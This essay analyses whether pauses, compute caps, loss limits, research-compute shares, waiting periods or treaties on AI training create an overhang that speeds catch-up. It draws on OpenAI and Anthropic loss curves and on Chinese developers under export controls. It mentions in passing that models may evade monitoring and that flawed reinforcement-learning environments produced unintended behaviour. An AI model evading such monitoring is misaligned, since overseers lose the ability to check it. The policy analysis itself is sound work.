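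The survey's author replies that AI accounts for much of the demand for the chips it uses, whereas racing cars account for almost none of the demand for jet engines. A ban on all AI development would therefore slow chip progress and leave less to catch up on. The reply is much weaker for a ban on only the largest training runs, which account for little of the demand for chips.

If better algorithms have contributed more than compute, as Kaplan's account of recent progress suggests, AI is less different from other technologies than the objection assumes. But a ban on large runs would leave most research on algorithms free to continue, unlike the war that stopped record attempts. The closest parallel in that respect is the nuclear moratorium, which stopped tests but let design work continue. The two main powers set a new record for testing in the first full year after it ended.

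## What the record of AI training shows about sudden catch-up

No government has imposed a binding pause on AI training and then lifted it. OpenAI's halts in 2026 come closest, but they were too short for any catch-up to be measurable. Scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI) have a margin of error of roughly three points either way for recent models. If the index rises by 15 points a year, three points equal about ten weeks of progress, so even a complete catch-up after a four-week stop would be too small to detect.

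The available evidence is indirect. OpenAI made little progress in pretraining for almost three years and then advanced quickly. Reinforcement learning suddenly got much more out of models and chips that developers already had. Chinese developers have worked with fewer chips than their US rivals. These cases can show how fast developers use accumulated gains, but not how investors and researchers would respond to a law that stopped everyone at once.

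### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI published its pretraining losses on 22 November 2026, when *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued that developers should compare their models by this measure. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 one of about 0.91 (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). The loss then hardly moved between GPT-4, from March 2023, and GPT-5.2, from December 2025, except in GPT-4.5, a larger model (Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). It fell steeply starting with GPT-5.3, and by November 2026 OpenAI had a model at about 0.76.

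Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two connected straight lines to the data, leaving out OpenAI's newest internal model. In their fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios between four and ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish technology site.

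The ratio is high partly because the earlier period was so flat. At the new rate, the loss fell by about 0.12 between February and mid-November, which would have taken more than five years at the earlier rate. But the loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which Epoch AI dates a year apart. At that rate, a fall of 0.12 would have taken a year and a half.

Converting the loss into effective compute also gives a less dramatic figure. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the part of the loss that better training can remove is proportional to C^(−0.05), and that the loss fell from 0.90 to 0.76. If training could remove all of the loss, this fall required about 29 times as much effective compute. If 0.30 of the loss is unavoidable, it required about 200 times as much. Effective compute normally grows 12-fold a year, so OpenAI made between 1.4 and 2.1 years of normal progress in the 11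 months after GPT-5.2, or up to about 2.3 times the normal speed, though the exponent is assumed rather than measured from OpenAI's models.

### Whether OpenAI was using up an overhang

One reading is that OpenAI had built up an overhang and released it. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary research, and then used its spare compute in one or more larger runs. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

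The dates are consistent with this account. gw estimates that Spud and the base model behind GPT-6.2 were five or six months apart, and outsiders think OpenAI's largest training runs take three or four months. gw doesn't claim the account is certain, but considers it the default explanation and faults METR for leaving it out.

The main alternatives have different implications for a pause:

| Explanation | Would it be the release of an overhang? |
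|---|---|
| Larger data centres | Only if OpenAI could have trained on that much compute earlier |
| Better algorithms and data | Only if OpenAI had the methods earlier but had not used them at full scale |
| AI help with research | No, because it speeds up the discovery of new methods |
| A change of tokenizer | No, because it changes the measurement and not the model |
| A small or unrepresentative test set | No, for the same reason |

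OpenAI's published data don't show whether the fall in loss came from larger runs or from better methods or data. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute. If the new models lay on the same curve as the old ones, larger runs would explain the fall. If their loss was lower than the old curve predicts for their compute, better methods or data would explain at least part of it. To tell whether OpenAI could have made the larger runs a year earlier, we would also need to know when its chips came into service and what it used them for before those runs.

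AI help with research is a weak explanation for the start of the break. If OpenAI released Spud in March after three or four months of pretraining, it must have settled on the main design by about the end of 2025. Any AI help with that design came from the weaker models available at the time. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) also expects better algorithms to take longer to show up in pretraining than in later training stages, and guesses at a delay of three to six months. AI could have helped much more with GPT-6 and GPT-6.2.

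A change of tokenizer might explain part of the flat period. OpenAI introduced a new one with GPT-4o in 2024, and Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that the published losses may not be adjusted for it. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so each token tends to cover more text and is harder to predict. If tokens became 5% longer, a model that predicted the same text equally well would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. Unadjusted losses could therefore show no improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o even if the newer model predicted text better.

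That would make the break look sharper than it was, but it wouldn't explain the fall in 2026. To get from 0.90 to 0.76 by changing the tokenizer alone, OpenAI would have had to make its tokens about 16% shorter.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. But OpenAI measured every model on the same text. If that text is unusually easy or hard, all the models' results are affected, so the differences between models are more reliable than the individual values.

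A more serious problem is that the test set consists entirely of code from one company. Raschka suggests that some pretraining gains may come from working out how much code to include in the training data. A model trained on more code would do better on OpenAI's test even if it improved less at predicting other text.

### Anthropic's loss curve

On 4 December, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in response to Pachocki. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than in OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

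If the cause had been something both companies shared, such as better chips or AI help with research, we would expect similar breaks in both curves. Instead, the break was sharp at the company whose pretraining had stalled and mild at the one whose pretraining hadn't, as we would expect if gw's explanation is right. The comparison is rough, because the companies used different test sets and METR warns against comparing the numbers directly. But together with Brockman's remark, it makes catch-up the most likely explanation for a good part of OpenAI's acceleration.

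This catch-up would still differ from one that follows a pause. OpenAI's pretraining was held back by its own difficulties, and AI Impacts excluded such cases from its survey of other technologies. OpenAI also kept training models throughout those years, including the very large GPT-4.5, so its engineers stayed in practice. After a ban on large runs, engineers would have to combine two years of new methods without that experience. OpenAI's recovery is therefore evidence that a developer can use stored gains within about a year under favourable conditions, with its staff, data centres and revenue intact.

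### Reinforcement learning in 2024

The reverse happened two years earlier, when capability sped up while OpenAI's loss barely changed. The ECI began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024, and METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete sped up by 40% that October, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's own models illustrate how little of this came from pretraining:

| Model | Release | Pretraining loss | ECI score |
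|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | 125.8 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | About 0.90 | 128.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.88 | 137.2 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.90 | 146.8 |

OpenAI's models gained 2.5 points in the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, then 18.5 points in the 11 months between GPT-4o and o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) uses slightly different scores, 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

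Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether such gains were a jump, a lasting acceleration or both. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data for each of four measures of capability, then checked how well each curve predicted the following six months. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, described three of the measures best. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

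The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each task and can't use outside tools. Developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on these conditions. The other three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The acceleration in 2024 may therefore have been much weaker in work that is harder to check.

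We would expect a one-off jump like this when developers start to use a gain that was already available. By 2024, OpenAI had capable pretrained models and plenty of chips, and lacked only a good way to train models to reason at length. This is an overhang in the older sense, in which the hardware arrives before the algorithms. Epoch AI cautions that developers increased reinforcement learning, the length of models' reasoning and the compute used for each answer within the same few months, so it can't separate their effects in its data.

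The faster progress after the jump may have come from the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, which can't continue for long. dprkay thinks reinforcement learning's share of training compute may already be too high to double again. The index showed no slowdown in early 2026.

### One company after another

Developers used this gain at different times. A recent addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), another LessWrong discussion, separates the index by company and finds that the acceleration in 2024 was almost entirely OpenAI's. Anthropic's progress also roughly doubled in speed, but in late 2025. Because each company sped up once, nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic was simply late to benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning.

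That conflicts with METR's assessment, which attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI help with research. Davidson (2026) notes in *Updates from METR report* that progress at Anthropic became about twice as fast although growth in its training compute did not speed up. Both explanations fit this, since AI could have helped researchers find better methods, or Anthropic could have shifted a larger share of its compute to reinforcement learning. METR saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not, though outsiders can't check most of it.

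Epoch AI's scores also don't fully fit nostalgebraist's account. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could already reason at length, came out in February 2025 and scored 7.5 points higher than its predecessor from four months earlier, so Anthropic apparently got part of the gain well before late 2025. If nostalgebraist is right about the rest, Anthropic, a leading developer, took more than a year to make full use of a method that its closest rival had shown to work, and caught up much more slowly than OpenAI did in pretraining.

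dprkay finds another possible case of catch-up in the scores that METR published for Anthropic's models. Among the larger Mythos models, scores rose by 27 to 29 points a year. The smaller Opus models improved faster, at about 35 points a year, perhaps because Anthropic could train them on the outputs of Mythos. They can't keep this up for long, because they would soon overtake the larger models.

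dprkay also thinks that the data fit a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast as before, as an alternative to METR's steady doubling. The error bars are wide enough that the difference could be noise.

### Why the index did not jump in 2026

Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break in early 2026, although we might expect a jump in the general capability of OpenAI's models if the company was catching up in pretraining that year. METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation on 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. They suggest that benchmark scores depend both on how well a model predicts each token and on how well it uses a long series of tokens to work through a problem, and that the balance between these abilities has changed from one OpenAI model to the next.

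OpenAI may therefore have made most of its progress through longer reasoning in 2024 and 2025, and more of it through better pretraining in 2026. Rapid progress in one would have replaced progress in the other, so the overall speed would have stayed about the same. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that received less review than its research reports. If the hypothesis is right, a developer can use up a large overhang in one part of training without a sudden change in overall capability, as long as progress elsewhere slows at about the same time. After a pause on all large training, however, several kinds of progress could speed up together.

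A jump might also not show up in the index. dprkay points out that researchers design new benchmarks in response to the latest models, and developers train their models with benchmarks in mind. Either practice could make progress look more linear than it is.

Some effects of lower loss did seem sudden. Pachocki wrote that a model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities between about 0.70 and 0.68. OpenAI would need five to six months to get from 0.76 to that range at its rate of progress since February 2026, compared with roughly three years at the earlier rate. If important abilities appear at particular levels of loss, catch-up in pretraining could bring several of them within months, even while a broad index of capability rises steadily.

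### Chinese developers under export controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so Chinese developers have worked under something like a cap on compute that their competitors have not faced. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, according to its December 2024 technical report. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower connections between chips. V3 used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a sixth of what GPT-4 used and a hundredth of what Grok 3 used a few months later.

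We can estimate how far Chinese models trailed by finding the first model from a US company with at least the same ECI score. The figures come from Epoch AI, except for the last row, which uses Epoch AI's later version of the index:

| Chinese model | Date | Score | First US model to match it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 125.5 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 14 months |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 129.3 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, May 2024 | 4 months |
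| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.3 | o1, December 2024 | 1 month |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 145.3 | o3, April 2025 | 3 months |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | June 2026 | 150.1 | GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | 8 months |

Each lag could easily be wrong by a few months. If DeepSeek-R1's true score were at the bottom of its confidence interval, the first US model to match it would be o1-preview, and the lag would be four months instead of one. Kimi K2.7 Code scores only a fraction of a point above GPT-5, which OpenAI released ten months earlier, so a slightly lower score could raise its lag to ten months.

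The lag was shortest just after reasoning models appeared. DeepSeek built R1 by applying reinforcement learning to the base model of V3, and released it about four months after OpenAI introduced o1-preview. A developer with far less compute could therefore achieve much of the same gain within months. The lag then grew again. By early December 2025, no Chinese model in Epoch AI's data had matched o3, which was almost eight months old. This may be because US developers were by then spending much more compute on reinforcement learning, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm that.

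A limit on chips did not prevent Chinese developers from using better algorithms. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 scored 10.7 points higher than GPT-4 with a sixth of the training compute. It scored about two points lower than Grok 3, which used a hundred times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, and the two scores' margins of error overlap. At the growth rates used earlier, an eight-month lag corresponds to about a fivefold gap in effective compute, far less than one would expect from the difference in chips.

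Export controls are not a clean test of a compute cap, however. Some of the differences make a cap look weaker than it would be if it applied to everyone:

- **Learning from US models.** Chinese developers can train on the outputs of better American models, so the lag may partly measure how long it takes to copy them. If every developer had to obey the same cap, nobody would have a much stronger model to copy.
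- **Smuggled and rented chips.** Developers that get restricted chips illegally, or rent them in other countries, have more compute than the controls are meant to allow. DeepSeek's figure for V3 also covers only the final run and not the experiments that led to it.

Open publication makes the comparison harder to interpret, but it does not necessarily make the comparison overstate how well developers would do under a universal cap. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot have all released the weights of some of their best models, so they can learn from each other and US developers can learn from them. Developers could keep learning from each other in this way under such a cap.

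Unlike a cap on the largest runs, export controls also limit the chips available for experiments and for serving customers. Chinese developers may therefore have found fewer new methods of their own than they would have under such a cap.

The Chinese case also cannot show how quickly developers would catch up once a restriction ended, because the controls have changed several times but have never ended. If they did, Chinese developers would already have many of the latest methods and would mainly lack chips. They could rent some chips immediately, but new data centres would take a year or more to build.

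## How different caps and delays change the overhang

US export controls limit how many chips Chinese developers can get, but not which methods they use. The slowdown proposals of 2026 would limit other things, such as the size of a training run, the share of a company's compute that goes to research, or the use of a new model in building the next. Each design would make developers postpone different gains, so the size of the overhang would differ too.

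The table compares the main designs after two years. It uses the growth rates from earlier sections, which are 6x a year for algorithms, 4.8x for compute per frontier run and 2.3x for the stock of chips. A year of normal progress multiplies effective compute by about 29 (6 × 4.8), so a k-fold gap equals ln k / ln 28.8 years of normal progress. The results are rough, and none comes from the proposals themselves.

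| Design | What keeps growing | Overhang after two years | How it could end gradually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ceiling on compute per run | Chips; methods, which developers keep using | 6 months | Raise the ceiling on a schedule |
| Ceiling that doubles every year | The same | 1 month | Already built in |
| All compute serves customers | Chips, revenue and data | 6 months | Switch to minimum shares |
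| At least 70% for customers and 25% for open safety research | Chips and revenue; methods slowly | Up to 9 months | Lower the minimums in steps |
| At most 15% for capabilities research | The same | Up to 5 months | Raise the cap in steps |
| Limit on pretraining loss | Chips, methods and data | Up to 19 months | Set successive limits |
| Waiting period before a model helps with research | Nearly everything | Up to the length of the period | Shorten the period |
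| Treaty covering chips, runs and research | Very little | Close to none | Allow larger runs at monitored sites |

### Ceilings on compute per run

Suppose a law forbids any training run larger than today's largest. Developers would keep applying better algorithms, so after two years a run at the cap would have 36 times the effective compute of one today. The stock of chips would also grow 5.3-fold, but developers couldn't use that growth in a single run. If the cap were then lifted, they could use the extra chips to jump ahead by about six months of normal progress. The cap would have put them 11 months behind, so their first large runs could recover about half of the lost time.

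If the ceiling instead doubled every year, progress would still be about a quarter slower than normal. But after two years, developers would have only 1.3 times as much computing power as the ceiling let them use in a run, a gap equivalent to one month of progress. A ceiling that rose as fast as the stock of chips would leave no gap.

A government that has already imposed a fixed ceiling can still end it gradually. If it raises the ceiling by 4.8x a year, runs grow at their old pace while the stock of chips grows by 2.3x. Developers then use up the 5.3-fold gap in

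ln 5.3 / (ln 4.8 − ln 2.3) ≈ 2.3 years,

and progress is never faster than it was before the restriction.

However, compute ceilings don't limit algorithmic progress. To keep the best models at today's level, a regulator would have to lower the ceiling sixfold every year, and developers would then save up better methods as well as chips. Tenobrus of METR, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, thinks pretraining loss is a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, because so much of the recent acceleration comes from gains in compute efficiency.

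### Limits on pretraining loss

A limit on loss works like a compute cap that tightens as algorithms improve, but nobody has to estimate how fast they are improving. Pachocki proposes common limits, based on loss and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The milestone for crossing a limit might be a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning, according to the passage that Davidmanheim (2026) quotes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, a LessWrong post. Pachocki hopes more limits would follow the first.

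Successive limits would release the overhang in steps, with larger steps if the limits were further apart. On the earlier assumptions about how loss responds to compute, reducing loss from 0.76 to 0.70 takes 5 to 16 times as much effective compute, or six to ten months of normal progress. Reducing it by 0.02 takes only two or three months. Closely spaced limits would therefore make the ending smoother, but developers and auditors would have to agree on a new milestone much more often, particularly because OpenAI's loss is falling about seven times as fast as it did before 2026.

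A loss limit leaves the largest overhang in the table, because developers can't fully use better pretraining methods or additional chips until the limit is lifted. Larsen and colleagues call the overhang significant unless the limit is paired with limits on algorithmic progress. Companies would have an incentive to keep looking for better algorithms to use later, and others might steal those algorithms. If the industry relaxed the limit, or one company broke it, capabilities could quickly return to near the original trend.

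Pachocki lists four difficulties with the proposal, and Anthropic's reply raises another, overhang. As Lorica summarises the argument, companies could spend the time under the limit finding better ways to train models.

*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that Kaplan sees three drawbacks in using loss to set a limit. One is that loss misses the effect of reinforcement learning, so a falling loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

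Kaplan's second drawback is that developers could easily cheat by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its loss is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, and could search for subtler ones by reading the training code and giving the model a little extra training to bring out hidden abilities. They would find it harder to judge a company that changed its tokenizer or training objective for reasons that might be genuine.

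Even honest companies would need a common way to measure loss. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token and would make them look closer to any fixed limit. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset to test every company's models.

The third drawback is that limiting only pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks models train on, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

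That shift would shrink the overhang, because developers can use gains from reinforcement learning immediately and would have less to catch up on later. But it would also make the limit less effective. Larsen and colleagues think developers could plausibly create a superhuman AI researcher from today's pretrained models through later training alone. If so, the limit could fail long before anyone had to decide how to end it.

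Kaplan would therefore also track models' overall capability after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. Limiting overall capability would close the reinforcement learning loophole, but developers would then have to hold back those gains too, so the overhang would be larger than under a limit on loss alone.

### Limits on research compute

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, prefers to limit the compute that companies use for research. The simplest of its August 2026 proposals is the stopgap rule that all compute must serve outside customers. Under the table's assumptions, a three-month halt of this kind would store only about three weeks of progress, because experiments would stop along with training.

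As a next step, the AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Larsen and Dean's example company has 7% of its compute idle, so these shares would presumably have to apply only to compute in use.

Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from their safety research, so auditors would not have to judge whether it was really about safety. Competitors could then use any method that also improved capabilities, which discourages companies from using the safety share to get ahead. But publishing such a method would add to every company's overhang at once.

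In the model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), extra safety compute delays new capabilities if it is taken from capabilities research, but not if it is taken from customers. The 70% minimum for customers ensures that most of it would come from capabilities research.

Larsen and Dean's simpler November plan would have companies use no more than 15% of their compute for capabilities work from January 2027. The rest would go mainly to serving customers and to safety research. The illustrative company uses 66% for capabilities work, made up of 64% for research and about 2% for serving customers where the results feed back into training.

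Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that this cap would delay the intelligence explosion, the point at which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by a year. They aren't very confident in any detail of the plan. The formula in Tadepalli gives a way to check whether the estimate is reasonable. If research labour stays the same and research compute falls from 66% to 15% of the total, software progress continues at

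(15/66)^0.45 ≈ 0.51

of its normal speed. What would have taken one year then takes nearly two. A delay of a year would therefore fit a forecast in which the explosion would otherwise come about a year after the cap began, in early 2028.

This check probably understates the slowdown, because the cap also covers AI systems that companies use as researchers. If losing these systems halved research labour, progress would fall to about 35% of its normal speed, and the cap would cause the same one-year delay even if the explosion had been due in mid-2027. But research that needs little compute could continue almost unaffected. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, treat activities that use little compute as negligible, which keeps the rule simple. According to Barnett's list, however, developers could have found half of recent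 pretraining innovations with very little compute.

The overhang under a share limit doesn't keep growing as the gap under a fixed ceiling does, because research compute grows along with the developer's stock of chips. Whether the cap lasts one year or five, a developer that raises research from 15% of its compute back to 66% gets 4.4 times as much research compute. If its training runs grow in proportion, that equals five months of normal progress. The overhang could be smaller, since the developer might have kept its runs at full size during the cap by doing fewer experiments.

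After two years under the cap, frontier models would be about 17 months behind their normal path, and developers would not recover most of the lost time at once. More than half of the remaining 12 months would be research that nobody had done. This is the main advantage of limiting research rather than its results. Larsen and colleagues make a related point when they compare loss limits with other forms of pacing, but they acknowledge that moving compute back to capabilities research could cause a spike in progress.

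A government could avoid most of the spike by raising the cap in steps. If it let research compute grow by 28% every two months, its share would rise from 15% to 66% over a year. The extra compute would add about 44% to that year's normal growth in effective compute, instead of adding five months' worth of growth at once. The AI Futures Project would base the amount of compute companies must devote to customers and safety on measured capabilities, which could slow the steps further if models improved faster than expected.

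Either approach requires somebody to check how companies use their chips. Larsen and Dean suggest that companies log every job, sort the jobs into categories and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. In a supplement, they argue that a company determined to cheat could get around the basic version, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company at the 15% cap might really be using 21%, and its research would be about 16% faster than the cap is meant to allow.

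In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that nearly every restriction on the inputs to AI research needs verified disclosures of how companies use their compute, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. The disclosures would also help when a restriction ends, because regulators would need to know within weeks if a company was moving chips back to the restricted work faster than the schedule allowed.

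### Waiting periods

A waiting period lets developers train a new model but stops them from using it to build the next one. Anthropic will try this voluntarily, alongside its postponed pretraining run, by waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. Amodei proposes that legislation start with 60 to 90 days and let a government agency extend the period substantially. The AI Futures Project has suggested that companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

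During the waiting period, a better model exists but researchers keep working with an older one. Larsen and colleagues call this an "AI capability" overhang. It never gets larger than the waiting period, because an older model becomes available for research as each new one starts to wait. But if the rule ended, companies could move their researchers from nine-month-old models to the newest ones the same day, since they would need no new training run or chips.

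*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) defines a freeze as a fixed level of capability above which companies may not use models for AI research. If the level never rises, the gap between the models companies have and the models they may use grows every month. A two-year freeze could leave researchers with tools two years behind the best available, and they would get all of that improvement at once when the freeze ended. Raising the permitted level every few months would make the freeze similar to a waiting period.

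Even a series of 14-day periods seems to add little time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, generously assumes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it. Waiting 14 days each time would add 6 × 14 = 84 days. Häggström calls the offer inadequate and objects that Anthropic is unwilling to adopt the longer periods unless its competitors do too.

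The 84 days also assume that no progress happens and no overhang builds up while the new model waits. In practice, researchers would continue with the previous model, so the actual delay would be shorter. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports results from a model that allows for this:

| Restriction | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
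|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The figures are medians of very wide ranges. The estimate for 60 to 90 days assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could avoid most of the delay by releasing many small upgrades. Lifland also estimates that postponing one pretraining run by six weeks, while other research continues, delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, perhaps slightly more.

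By these estimates, waiting periods are a mild restriction and create a small overhang. Compute caps slow research from the first day, whereas waiting periods matter more as AI does more of the research. In their comparison, elifland and romeo rate the two about equally, slightly prefer compute caps, and would ideally combine them. A combination would also be easier to end gradually, because a government could first shorten the waiting period and later let companies move chips back into research.

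### Limits on risk

The last of the AI Futures Project's August proposals limits risk directly. Outside assessors would estimate how dangerous each company's work was, and the government might require each company to keep the risk of its work causing an existential catastrophe below 1% per month. A company could advance as soon as it had good evidence that the next step was safe, so the restriction would ease whenever safety improved. The AI Futures Project considers this the best rule in principle, but the rule would take longer to prepare and depend on subjective judgements.

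A risk limit might also leave an overhang. Companies could meet the limit by agreeing to use safer algorithms that were ten times less efficient, which the AI Futures Project sees as one of the idea's advantages. But they would still know how to use the more efficient ones. If the agreement broke down, a company that switched back would have ten times as much effective compute without buying more chips, a gain equal to about eight months of normal progress.

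### Moving chips to customers or making fewer of them

Several of these designs would move chips from research to serving paying customers. IFP, a Washington think tank, has proposed a similar policy that would apply only if automated AI research crossed a danger threshold. It would then give companies incentives to shift compute and staff towards running models and developing applications.

This approach protects companies' income. In Larsen and Dean's example, the company can serve about 2.7 times as many tokens. Even if the extra supply halved the price, revenue would rise by about a third. The company would have the money and a reason to order more chips, all of which it could later use for training.

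Limiting chip production stops this stock from growing. Suppose a company with the equivalent of a million H100s has to halt frontier training for two years and uses its chips to serve customers instead. If its stock grows 2.3x a year, it will have 5.3 million by the end of the pause and could move 3.5 million of them to research within weeks. If production only replaces worn-out chips, it will still have one million and could move 660,000 to research.

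The choice interacts with the treatment of algorithms, as the overhang after two years shows:

| | Algorithmic research continues | Algorithmic research stops |
|---|---|---|
| Stock of chips grows by 2.3x a year | 1.6 years | 0.5 years |
| Stock of chips stays the same | 1.1 years | None |

Chip limits alone would therefore leave most of the overhang in place.

Limits on construction have another advantage, though, because they keep slowing developers after they end. A court can strike down a compute cap in a day, and a company can reassign its chips almost as quickly. But data centres and chip factories take a long time to build, so if governments had held down construction, developers would recover gradually even if the restriction ended without any plan.

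It may also be unnecessary to halt chip growth completely. If the company's stock grew 2.3-fold last year, it added about 565,000 chips. Adding the same number in each of the next two years would bring the total to 2.1 million instead of 5.3 million, and reduce the hardware part of the overhang from six months to under three. Chip makers could keep their factories running, and customers would still get more capacity each year.

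Governments might instead allow new data centres to serve customers but require connections between chips that are too slow for large training runs. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained V3 on chips with deliberately limited connections, which suggests that this requirement would achieve little on its own. Slower connections would be more useful for delaying the largest runs than for preventing them.

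A government may also want the chips to accumulate, seeing the overhang that worries advocates of a pause as a useful reserve. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the main US advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, rather than being a few months ahead in research. Moving chips from research to customers would preserve that advantage, and the United States could quickly move them back if China refused to slow down. Limiting its own chip production would reduce the advantage unless China accepted the same limits.

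### An international agreement on chips

Only an agreement between the main AI powers could limit chips without giving one of them an advantage. Lifland thinks reducing the risks to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, so doing it would probably require such an agreement. Amodei also wants the United States to work with China on AI safety, but would keep export controls.

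Lifland's preferred options include Plan A, the AI Futures Project's own proposal, and Plan S, a draft agreement from MIRI. Under Plan S, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips, check how their owners use them and ban research towards dangerously capable AI. This covers the two largest sources of overhang, but tracking chips does not stop their number from growing. If the research ban worked and the number of chips kept growing by 2.3x a year, a two-year agreement would still leave an overhang of about six months.

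The ban on research would be harder to verify than the limits on chips, because an algorithm can start as an idea on a whiteboard and a small experiment may need only a few chips. Research done in secret or outside the agreement would add to the overhang by an amount that inspectors couldn't measure.

The same inspections could let members end the agreement gradually. If inspectors can already check that no run exceeds a certain size, members can raise that limit by a fixed factor each year and confirm that everyone keeps to it. This works only if the members agree to end the treaty together. If one withdraws, the others may resume at full speed for fear of falling behind, using the overhang they have accumulated by then. Limits on the number of chips provide some protection in that case, because a country that withdraws has to build new data centres first.

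### Overhang as a problem of design

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) considers it a blunder to halt AI progress and then resume it in a worse position. Leicht is more sympathetic to pacing, but the estimates above suggest that the choice between a pause and pacing matters less than what each one limits. A halt in which companies do no research leaves a smaller overhang than a loss limit that allows every model up to that limit.

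For many advocates of a slowdown, overhang is therefore a reason to design a pause well rather than to reject every pause. A restriction directly slows progress, while the faster progress afterwards is a side effect that depends on the details. Anyone who objects to a particular proposal because of overhang should be able to say what would accumulate under it, how much, and why developers could use it all at once. Larsen and colleagues, for example, accept that loss limits would create a significant overhang but still support them, partly because the limits might last or end gradually. They would support the proposal much more strongly if it also restricted algorithmic research.

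The argument is less reassuring if a pause begins when AI systems are very close to automating AI research. Governments might act only after AI had caused mass unemployment, for example, and by then a small improvement in algorithms could start a rapid feedback loop. Six months of stored progress would then be far more dangerous than it would be today. A cap on compute per run would be a particularly poor choice at that point, because developers could cross the threshold with better algorithms while obeying the rule. A pause that late would have to restrict algorithmic research from the start.

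## Whether society gains from a delay that is followed by faster progress

Even a well-designed restriction may be followed by faster progress that cancels some of the delay. Suppose a two-year pause ends in a burst that recovers one year of progress. Dangerous systems then arrive a year later than they otherwise would have, but society passes through the last stages before them more quickly. Whether society benefits overall depends on how useful the time is at each stage.

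### The case against a pause

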